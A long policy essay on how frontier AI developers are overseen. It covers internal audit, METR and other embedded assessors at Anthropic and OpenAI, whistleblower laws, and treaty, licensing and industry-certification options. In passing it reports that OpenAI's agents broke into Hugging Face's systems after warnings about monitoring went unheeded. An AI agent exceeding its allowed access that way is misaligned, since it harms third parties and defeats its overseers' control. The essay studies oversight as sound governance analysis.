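In an earlier version of its safety framework, Anthropic promised to commission an outside review about once a year and to carry out internal reviews more often, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares developers' frameworks. The outside review would be limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". This is a modest aim, but outsiders have little reason to trust a firm on outcomes if it can't show that it followed its own procedure.

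### Evidence from banks and other companies

There seems to be no study yet of whether internal audit makes a frontier developer safer. The best-known evidence from banking concerns risk management, the second of the three lines, rather than internal audit. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) studied more than 70 large American banking groups between 1995 and 2010. It scored each group on the strength and independence of its risk function, using details such as whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives and how often the board's risk committee met.

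Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and performed better. Their shares also fell less on the worst 5 per cent of trading days, which is how the study measured the risk of extreme losses. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of such losses in the next.

A cautious bank might both avoid risky loans and pay its chief risk officer well, in which case giving a reckless bank a well-paid risk officer might change very little. Measuring risk in the year after the score makes it less likely that the risk explains the score, but a lasting difference in caution could still explain both.

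*Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2015) used confidential data on internal audit departments at American companies and combined several measures of their quality. Companies with better internal audit were less likely to have a known case of misconduct by managers, even after Ege allowed for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor.

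The same doubt applies, since honest managers may be more willing to pay for good auditors, and dishonest ones may underfund them. The data also include only the misconduct that somebody discovered. If good auditors uncover more of it, the raw figures could understate how much they prevent.

Schuett cites Coram, Ferguson and Moroney (2008), who used a fraud survey of 491 organisations in Australia and New Zealand. They found that organisations with internal audit were more likely to detect and report theft by staff or outsiders. Those that outsourced all their internal audit were less likely to do so than those that did at least some of it themselves. This gives some support to Gomez and colleagues' preference for an in-house team, although organisations that outsource may differ in other ways. The findings also mean that a developer whose auditors report many failures isn't necessarily worse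 than one whose auditors report none.

Schuett cites other research linking internal audit to stronger internal controls, better financial performance and lower perceived risk. Perceived risk is a doubtful measure, since an audit might reassure managers without making anything safer. The evidence would be more convincing if a regulator required internal audit at some firms earlier than at similar ones, so that researchers could compare them. The existing studies make it reasonable to expect some benefit, but they can't show how large it would be at an AI company.

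### Which developers have internal audit?

In the clearest case, Microsoft (2026) states that its *Frontier Governance Framework* is subject to "independent internal audit and board oversight". Executives make the final decision on releasing a model and judge whether the staff who recommended release assessed the risks in good faith. Internal auditors could usefully check both. But Microsoft doesn't say in the framework whether its auditors have ever examined a frontier model's release, or whether any of them have the skills to do so.

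METR quotes accountability commitments from AI developers' safety frameworks. The passages from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta describe various reviews and ways for staff to raise concerns, but none mentions internal audit. These are excerpts, and a company may have internal auditors that its safety framework doesn't mention. Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta both have them, as large listed companies normally do, but outsiders can't tell whether those auditors examine AI models' dangerous abilities as well as the accounts.

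Selling shares to the public may change Anthropic's position. It applied to list them on Nasdaq, which requires companies to have an audit committee but, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, doesn't require internal audit. American law will also require Anthropic's managers to assess its financial controls every year. That requirement gives the company a reason to hire people with auditing skills, though not necessarily to have them check its safety tests.

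Anthropic's safety process gives internal auditors plenty to check. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the chief executive and the officer in charge of the safety framework normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk. Sharma asks who makes sure the company gets those approvals before it proceeds.

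An internal auditor could answer that by checking each risk report for that argument and looking for the two approvals. Sharma also wants companies to record who overrode a safeguard, and why, before a release. An auditor who found a release with an override but no such record could report a clear breach without judging whether the model was safe.

Recent rules and promises have not settled which AI firms will have internal audit. The White House accord includes an internal checking team but does not require it to be independent. *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, from ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, lists those to whom the EU's code of practice assigns responsibility, and includes internal auditors only "if available".

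Schuett thinks that frontier AI will eventually need regulation, and that it may require developers to have internal audit, as banking rules already do for banks. Until then, a developer could remove much of the doubt by publishing one page a year with the number of safety audits its internal auditors completed and the number of serious findings that managers had not yet fixed.

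## How information gets out: outside assessors and staff who report

Internal auditors can tell a board what its managers left out, but their reports normally stay inside the company. Regulators read what the company files, and foreign governments mostly read what the company publishes. Managers who may want the model released write or approve nearly all of these documents. The board is better placed, but it too can only ask about problems that somebody has mentioned. People who oversee a developer therefore need some information that its managers don't control, either from outside assessors who have examined the evidence or from staff who report what they have seen.

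### Testing a model, checking a company and staying on

The most familiar job for an external assessor is testing models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. The testers included the American and British government institutes and METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work, among other things. Such tests can contradict the company's own results before a model is released, but testers usually don't learn who in the company read their results.

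In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) propose compliance reviews, in which an independent outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. The reviewer could make the same checks as an internal auditor, but their career doesn't depend on the company and they may be able to publish their findings. Homewood and colleagues expect these reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely. They also expect drawbacks, including the risk of leaks, the staff time required, and damage to a company's reputation when the reviewer finds problems.

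The reviewer checks whether a company follows its framework, not whether the framework is good, so a company that had just deleted an inconvenient threshold would pass. Homewood and colleagues also distinguish their proposal from an audit of legal compliance, but that difference has shrunk since they wrote, because a reviewer who finds a large developer ignoring its framework has now probably also found a breach of California law.

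Embedded assessors stay at the company instead of leaving when a test or review is done, so they can follow a decision as the company makes it. They also depend less on what the company thinks to show them. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it worked from internal documents that the company shared, written answers and interviews with key staff. That approach can work well, but the reviewer has to know what to ask for, whereas an assessor with a login to the internal systems can search them directly.

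### METR at Anthropic, four organisations at OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded assessors and urged its competitors to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Its six members have company computers, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

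OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements it made in mid-November with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, known for testing whether models deceive people; Transluce, which builds tools for studying how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that examines models' inner workings.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| What do they examine? | Risks across the company, including how far AI speeds up its research | A scope that OpenAI agrees with each organisation |
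| How much can they see? | Nearly as much as the company's own risk team | What the agreed scope allows |
| Can they publish? | Yes, Anthropic has no veto | Yes, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| What can the company redact? | Non-public information, but METR can disclose that it did so | Confidential information |
| Who pays? | METR's donors, though METR uses free access to models | METR takes no fee from AI companies, while Goodfire is a business |
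| Who can end it? | Anthropic, since no law obliges it to continue | OpenAI, for the same reason |

OpenAI's four outside assessors use different methods, so they are less likely to all overlook the same problem, and if the company fell out with one, three others would still be watching. But OpenAI agrees the scope of their work with them, which weakens the arrangement by giving the company a say in the questions they ask. A scope can also miss unexpected problems. Early in 2026, for example, few people drawing one up would have thought to include whether anyone at OpenAI was reading the alarms from its test network.

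Anthropic's criteria say an independent evaluator should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria can be hard to meet. Accenture, for example, sells its clients services built on Anthropic's models. In OpenAI's case, the awkward tie is to a competitor, Anthropic, which invested in Goodfire's 2025 funding round.

### What the assessors have been able to publish

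METR publicly criticised Anthropic before getting a desk at the company. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the report drew on a staff survey too small to show much about the overall risk. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access, which is some evidence that an assessor can criticise a company publicly and keep working with it.

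METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the deeper access, agrees with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A company would normally prefer to keep such a disagreement private. Outsiders learned of this one on 5 November, almost four months later, which was too late for them to use it to influence what Anthropic did in July.

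METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely but leaves out more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence because it could have helped other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

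Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older and apparently worse terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, yet it redacted nothing. The METR reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. Reviewers with better access will probably have more of their work redacted, even when the company keeps its word.

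Readers then have to trust the assessor's judgement, which is difficult to make because, METR says, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies don't make standard claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. People trust an accountant's signature largely because another accountant, given the same books, would usually agree. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

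### Are they like bank examiners?

Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. American regulators keep examiners permanently at the largest banks, and the banks can't make them leave. The law lets those examiners see a bank's records and question its officers under oath, and deliberately lying to them is a crime. Their agency can fine the bank or remove its managers.

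METR has none of these powers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. Gyges also thinks an organisation of about 35 people is far too small for the job. If each of the six METR staff read 50 of the agent records flagged by Anthropic's monitors every working day, they would get through 1,500 a week, or about 1.5 per cent of the total. Six people may therefore be far too few to watch what Anthropic's agents do. They could still follow every major release, because there are only a few each year, so they may be enough to watch how the company makes its largest decisions.

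METR also has an advantage over bank examiners, because it can warn the public and they can't. Examiners' reports are confidential by law, and even the bank may not publish them. Examiners can force a bank to change, whereas METR has no such power over Anthropic. A foreign government might well still prefer an assessor in METR's position, since it would at least get to read the findings.

Bank examiners have a legal advantage over private assessors. A bank can show examiners a confidential memo from its lawyers without losing the right to keep that memo out of court. An AI developer that shows such a memo to a private assessor may lose that right, so its lawyers have a reason to withhold its frankest documents about legal risk.

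Examiners with legal powers can still miss problems. Dozens of federal examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in its London office lost about $6 billion. The next year, a US Senate subcommittee reported in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* that the bank had failed to give its regulator important information about the trades.

### Secrets and goodwill

METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it accepts a significant amount of free model use from the companies, and it needs access to their newest models to do its research. Gyges objects that this access is worth a great deal of money, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR's policy is to disclose conflicts it can't remove, which lets readers discount its findings accordingly.

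So far METR's criticism has done Anthropic little harm, because the two agreed that the risk was low. METR would find it much harder to write that a model due out next week was dangerous, knowing that Anthropic could end the arrangement. METR might publish anyway, and Anthropic would look terrible if it responded by withdrawing METR's access. But a smaller assessor with one large client might soften its wording without anyone outside noticing.

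Every assessor is another place from which secrets can leak. METR disclosed two security incidents from 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Having assessors work on the developer's own computers reduces the risk, but it also lets the developer see what they look at.

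### What staff may report, and to whom

Assessors with wide access still need staff to tell them where to look. An employee can raise a concern with a manager or with internal auditors, if the company has them. If that fails, the employee's protection depends on who they are, what they report and who receives it.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, including, since August 2026, the AI Act. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend protection nationwide, but Congress has not passed it.

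| | EU directive | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection? | Employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants | Employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors |
| What may they report? | Breaches of the AI Act | A breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of federal law on AI, failures to deal with serious dangers, and security lapses that could let someone steal the technology |
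| Who may receive the report? | The company's own channel, a national authority or the EU's AI Office, and the public in limited cases | The state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above the employee, or a colleague with power to investigate | Federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress, or a superior in the company |

Under the directive, staff can report to an authority without telling the company first. They may go public if, for example, nobody took proper action on an earlier report or the danger is imminent. If a company punishes someone who made a protected report, it has to prove that it acted for another reason.

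But the directive covers only breaches of the law. Lawyers can still dispute how far the AI Act applies to a model that stays inside the company, so an engineer worried about such a model can't be sure there is a breach to report. The directive still protects an engineer who is mistaken but had reasonable grounds to believe there was a breach. Distance is probably a bigger problem, because a researcher in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office but would have trouble using European employment law against an American employer.

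California's law, SB 53, applies where most of the researchers are, but it covers fewer of them. It doesn't protect contractors or product engineers with no responsibility for risk, although an older state law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct. SB 53 also sets a high threshold for danger, defining a catastrophic risk as, roughly, one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The federal bill would let staff report serious dangers even when the company had broken no law, and it sets no minimum number of victims.

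SB 53's most useful provision for a board may be the anonymous reporting channel that large developers must run. Anyone who reports through it gets monthly updates, and the company must show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to show it to that person.

None of the three lists of recipients includes an outside assessor. The EU directive lets a company hire a third party to run its internal channel, so a developer could appoint its assessor but doesn't have to. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with the right expertise.

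### How the warnings at OpenAI travelled

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time, according to a passage from the investigation reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The two employees said the company added no security measures.

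So the warning went straight to people who could have acted on it but who also had a release date to meet. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several later signs of trouble in the weeks before the breach. OpenAI's own technical report later showed that the company had missed these signs or failed to act on them. In a Chinese summary of the New York Times investigation, Yang (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report seriously, has dedicated channels for raising concerns, and had slowed some of its AI development.

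Hindsight may make the emails look more decisive than they seemed at the time. Executives at a large company receive many warnings, and the public has seen only this exchange. Suppose staff send 50 warnings a year and two of them are right. An executive who ignores them all will be right 96 per cent of the time but will miss the two that mattered. A company can't act on every warning, but someone who isn't responsible for meeting a launch date could read them all and ask for a written answer.

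California's anonymous channel might have provided that. If the two employees were among those the law protects and had used the channel, directors should have seen both the warning and the executives' reply within about three months. An email to an executive has no such deadline and goes no further unless the executive forwards it.

### Three dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no more detail.

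The researchers dispute this. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, Balesni says he believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say he was careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says that talking to METR was his job.

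Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what information the three shared and which rule they broke. OpenAI may have a good reason for not explaining, since doing so could reveal the information or expose the company to a lawsuit. Both accounts could also be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality policy while telling an assessor something it needs to know. It then matters who decides what the assessor needs. Requiring staff to ask a manager before every message would again limit METR to what management selects, but letting them send anything they like would risk a careless message giving away a trade secret or a method of attack.

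The researchers fear that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals has made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI was right on every point, because most colleagues don't know the facts either. They know that three safety researchers lost their jobs and that one of them says he was dismissed over how he spoke to METR, so their safest response is to tell METR less. OpenAI signed its agreements with METR and the other assessors about five weeks later, so the assessors began work when staff had a new reason to be careful around them.

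Assessors can also discourage frank debate inside a company. A researcher who would tell a colleague "this result scares me" may not put it in writing if an outsider could quote it in a public report. AI assessors could keep their reports confidential, as the nuclear operators' association does, but foreign governments would then lose one of the few sources of information about these companies that the companies don't write.

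## What an international rule would need in order to rely on internal mechanisms

If an international rule relied on a developer's safety committee, somebody would have to check that the committee works and act when it doesn't, since foreign governments can't sit on it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) arranges the options by how intrusive they are. States could report on themselves, as they do on climate under the Paris Agreement. An international body could check how well states regulate their companies. At the intrusive end, inspectors could visit large data centres, much as they visit nuclear sites.

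*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty with intrusive inspections to halt progress towards AI that is far smarter than people at everything. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that states license developers and an international organisation audit the states. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), whose certificates governments could choose to recognise.

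| | International inspectors | Licensing by states | Industry certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must states do? | Admit inspectors, track AI chips and ban large training runs | License developers, models and data centres to an agreed minimum standard | Nothing yet, though they could require the certificate |
| What must firms do? | Keep their chips in monitored sites and avoid banned research | Give the regulator details of a model before training it, and have it evaluated | Follow common rules on testing and incident reports, if they join |
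| What evidence crosses the border? | Chip records, inspectors' findings and interviews with researchers | Evidence about the regulator, while most company secrets stay at home | The certificate, and perhaps an auditor's report |
| What is the sanction? | Economic sanctions on a state and, in the end, action to disrupt its AI projects | Other states refuse its AI products and withhold chips | Loss of the certificate, which matters only if governments or customers want it |
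| What is the strongest objection? | Sovereignty and military secrets | The sanction falls on a whole country, so others may not dare to use it | The firms could capture the body that certifies them |

### Inspectors from abroad

Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Nobody could lawfully train a new frontier model, so inspectors would have no frontier releases to examine. But a less drastic treaty could also use their proposal that states interview researchers and run whistleblower programmes, since counting chips can't show whether someone is doing banned research. They think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. An inspector with the right to interview a safety researcher could also ask whether she had objected to a release and, if so,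 who overruled her.

An AI agency could model the timing of its visits on nuclear inspections. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) schedules routine inspections according to the type of facility and the material it holds. The IAEA can also start a special inspection when it lacks the information it needs. The AI agency could visit each frontier developer twice a year and return early if an employee reported a problem.

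The IAEA works only with states' consent and can't enforce anything by itself, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) expects an AI agency to face similar limits. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an early proposal for an international AI organisation, predicted that states would hesitate to give up decisions on technology with military uses. They have more reason to hesitate now that a commercial model may be able to break into well-defended computer systems. Even if inspectors never saw a model's weights, a researcher explaining her objection would probably have to describe what the model can do.

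A government could also keep a model away from inspectors by calling it a defence project. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), civilian AI rules often exempt defence and national security, and governments often don't publish their rules for those areas.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews other common criticisms of an "IAEA for AI": the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, AI moves faster than institutions, and governments do not share a view of the danger as they did after Hiroshima. The last seems the most serious, because governments that agreed on the danger could do something about the other two. One proposal would have the UN convene an AI agency by 2028, but the United States and China would need to start negotiating at once. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for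 their own treaty does not exist, and suggest starting with measures to build confidence and transparency.

### Licences at home and audits from abroad

Under Trager and colleagues' plan, an International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies. Each country would license AI firms, large data centres and individual frontier models. A firm would have to describe its training methods, data and hardware before building a model, and the regulator would control access to the finished model. None of the suggested licence conditions covers who in the firm can stop a release. But the plan allows different standards, so a licence could require a safety committee with that power, much as banking rules require a risk committee.

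The organisation would then check whether the regulator gets results. Trager and colleagues take this idea from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, which assesses countries on eleven practical outcomes as well as on their laws. An auditor could ask an AI regulator for an example of a release it had delayed, and why. The American government might be able to give examples without usable reasons. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases "based on unspecified criteria". A government that does this has the power a licensing system needs, but without knowing the criteria, an auditor can't judge whether it uses that power consistently.

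Using domestic inspectors protects secrets better than using foreign ones, and it leaves enforcement to the authority that can fine a firm or close it down. Countries without the expertise could ask the international organisation to monitor firms for them, which might also make the results more credible. Trager and colleagues cite a comparison by Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who said that an inspection notice in a lift would be less credible if it named the building's owner as the inspector.

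The sanction is more doubtful. Certified countries would refuse goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Trager and colleagues would consider making these trade bans a condition of certification, so that governments would have to make an effort to avoid enforcing the rules. They cite research suggesting that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims.

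But if one American developer ignored its safety committee and the US government did nothing, the EU would have to shut out AI from every American company to apply the sanction, including many companies its own businesses depend on. It seems unlikely to do this over one release. The threat would work better against a small country with a single developer, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger version could unravel if a key market left.

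A narrower sanction would be easier to use. Importing countries could refuse one developer's products, as port inspectors detain one ship without banning every ship under its flag. Trager and colleagues mention tying trade to the monitoring of individual firms, but warn that this would be controversial because it applies one country's rules inside another. For release decisions, it still seems more promising than a broader sanction because it punishes the company that made the decision.

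### Certificates from the industry

SAFA would avoid the need for a treaty. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or in early 2027, without government oversight. That was still the plan in the latest detailed reports, from late September.

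According to Li's (2026) Chinese summary of that article, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, define how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or how it would divide the work with the US government's testing centre.

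The companies modelled the plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. But the law generally requires brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, and a government agency approves its rules, while SAFA would have neither form of legal backing. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. The three companies originally wanted federal oversight. Li reports that a draft White House order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three to agree on standards among themselves.

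The short list for scientific adviser shows how hard it would be to avoid capture. It included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its lists. Both candidates are well qualified, but METR assesses two of the companies behind SAFA and might need SAFA's accreditation, while Christiano helps to oversee one of them. The field has so few experts that almost anyone competent will have similar ties. SAFA could limit the companies' influence by giving outsiders a fixed share of the votes. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its votes equally among environmental, social and economic members.

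Capture could also hurt competitors. Li reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably escape the first round of assessments, but might later have to meet standards they had no part in writing. Some people in the industry worry that this would make it harder to enter the market.

If foreign governments accepted SAFA's certificates, a developer could satisfy several countries with one audit. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests extending the international networks that already help countries accept one another's certificates in other fields, and having governments favour certified systems when they buy AI. But each government has to make its own legal decision to recognise the certificates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an ISO 42001 certificate does not bring a presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act. The EU grants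 that presumption only for standards it has formally adopted for the purpose.

A certificate can also mean very little. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) warns that certification often fails through decoupling, because the holder doesn't follow the certified rules or the rules don't achieve their aim. Widespread recognition could make bad rules harder to change. If twenty governments had written a weak test for biological risk into their rules, SAFA would have to persuade all of them to accept a better one. The paper therefore recommends building certificates around lasting governance criteria and updating the technical criteria as AI changes. A good candidate for a lasting criterion is who can stop a release.

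### One overruled objection

Suppose that on 3 March a developer's safety team objects in writing to releasing a model because tests suggest it could help a novice make a toxin. The chief executive thinks the tests exaggerate the danger and releases the model on 10 March. The board learns of the objection on 10 April, when nobody has yet been harmed.

International inspectors who visited twice a year would on average find the objection about three months after the release, if they had the right to read such records. They could find it sooner if an employee contacted them and they made a special visit. They could then report the firm to the agency's governing council, but the order to take the model off the market would probably have to come from the home state.

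Only the licensing system offers a good chance of finding the objection before 10 March. If the firm had to attach any objection to its application for a release licence, the regulator could refuse the licence or ask for more tests. The chief executive might leave the objection out, but that would be a false statement to a regulator, which is much easier to punish than a disputable judgement about safety. The international organisation might hear of the case only years later, when it next audited the country, and could act only against the state.

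Under SAFA, outside testers might discover the toxin problem before release, even if they never heard of the objection. That would be more useful than finding the paperwork afterwards, if SAFA or a government had the power to delay the model. An accredited auditor who came once a year would find the overruled objection six months late on average, and by then the firm would probably have released another model. The rules on incident reports might not help either, because the firm might not class anything that had happened as an incident.

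From 10 April the board could act faster than any of these outsiders, by withdrawing the model or dismissing the chief executive. But if the firm had published the model's weights, nobody could take them back.

All three systems would improve if a written objection from the safety team had to go to the board's safety committee and the home regulator the same day. The firm would then have to wait ten working days before release, unless the committee approved an earlier date. In this example, the firm would have had to hold the model until about 17 March, and releasing it on 10 March would have been a clear breach. The rule would not give the safety team a veto, because the firm could still release the model after the wait if the committee and the regulator did nothing.

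None of the three systems would detect an objection that nobody wrote down. A researcher who expected to lose the argument might mention her worry over lunch and then sign a report calling the risk acceptable. The records would show a unanimous decision, just as they would if everyone had sincerely agreed and been wrong.

Outsiders also hear more about a company's caution than about the objections its managers overrule. Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reported on 28 September that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release a model called Astra 6.1, which had fallen short of safety standards in internal testing. A company has good reason to confirm that kind of decision, but very little reason to announce that it released a model over its safety team's objections.

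### What a firm could report abroad

A developer could tell foreign governments a few facts about its decisions without revealing how its models work. It could falsify or distort any of these facts, so each needs some kind of check.

| Fact to report | How a firm could mislead | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a training run, internal use or a release | Name a committee that managers never consult | Give the date on which the committee decided on each model |
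| How many models the firm trained, used internally and released, and how many it reviewed first | Class a new model as a minor update | Compare the list with records of computing use |
| How many written objections the safety team made, and how many managers overruled | Keep objections oral, or press staff to withdraw them | Let an outside assessor interview staff in private |
| How long each objection took to reach the board | Bury it in a long board paper, or backdate the minutes | Check electronic records and ask the directors |
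| How many serious audit findings remain open, and for how long | Regrade them as minor, or carry out fewer audits | Let the auditors set the grades, and report the number of audits |
| Changes to the safety committee's charter or the safety framework | Leave the text alone and redefine its terms in an internal manual | File all three documents with the home regulator |
| Departures of the heads of safety and internal audit, and any assessor who lost access | Describe a dismissal as a resignation | Offer the person a private interview with the regulator |

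Some of these figures could still be sensitive. The number of training runs might show a competitor how fast the firm is moving, and an overruled objection just before a launch might alert an attacker to a weakness in the new model. The firm could give its home regulator the details at once and send foreign governments the totals once a year. For anything more sensitive, governments could copy how the IAEA came to handle intelligence after secret nuclear sites were discovered in Iraq. As Trager and colleagues describe, the agency showed the material to only a few staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements and punished leaks.

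Governments would also have to interpret the numbers carefully. Suppose one firm released 12 models in a year, recorded six objections and overruled four of them, while another released 12 models and recorded no objections. Staff at the second firm may have been afraid to object, so its record wouldn't show that it was safer. If regulators punished firms for the number of objections they overruled, managers would have a reason to stop staff from recording any. It would be better to punish false reports and to require one named executive to sign each report.

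Even then, the figures would come from the firm. Chatham House observes that regulators largely lack the computing resources to evaluate frontier models themselves. Checking the facts in the table takes less computing power than testing a model, but it requires a legal right to see the original records and talk to staff.

Private interviews could be an effective way to find objections that a firm has hidden. Suppose five of the 30 people on a firm's safety team know about one such objection. An inspector who interviewed ten of the 30 at random would have about an 89 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the five. That person would still have to be willing to talk, and after the dismissals at OpenAI some people might not be.
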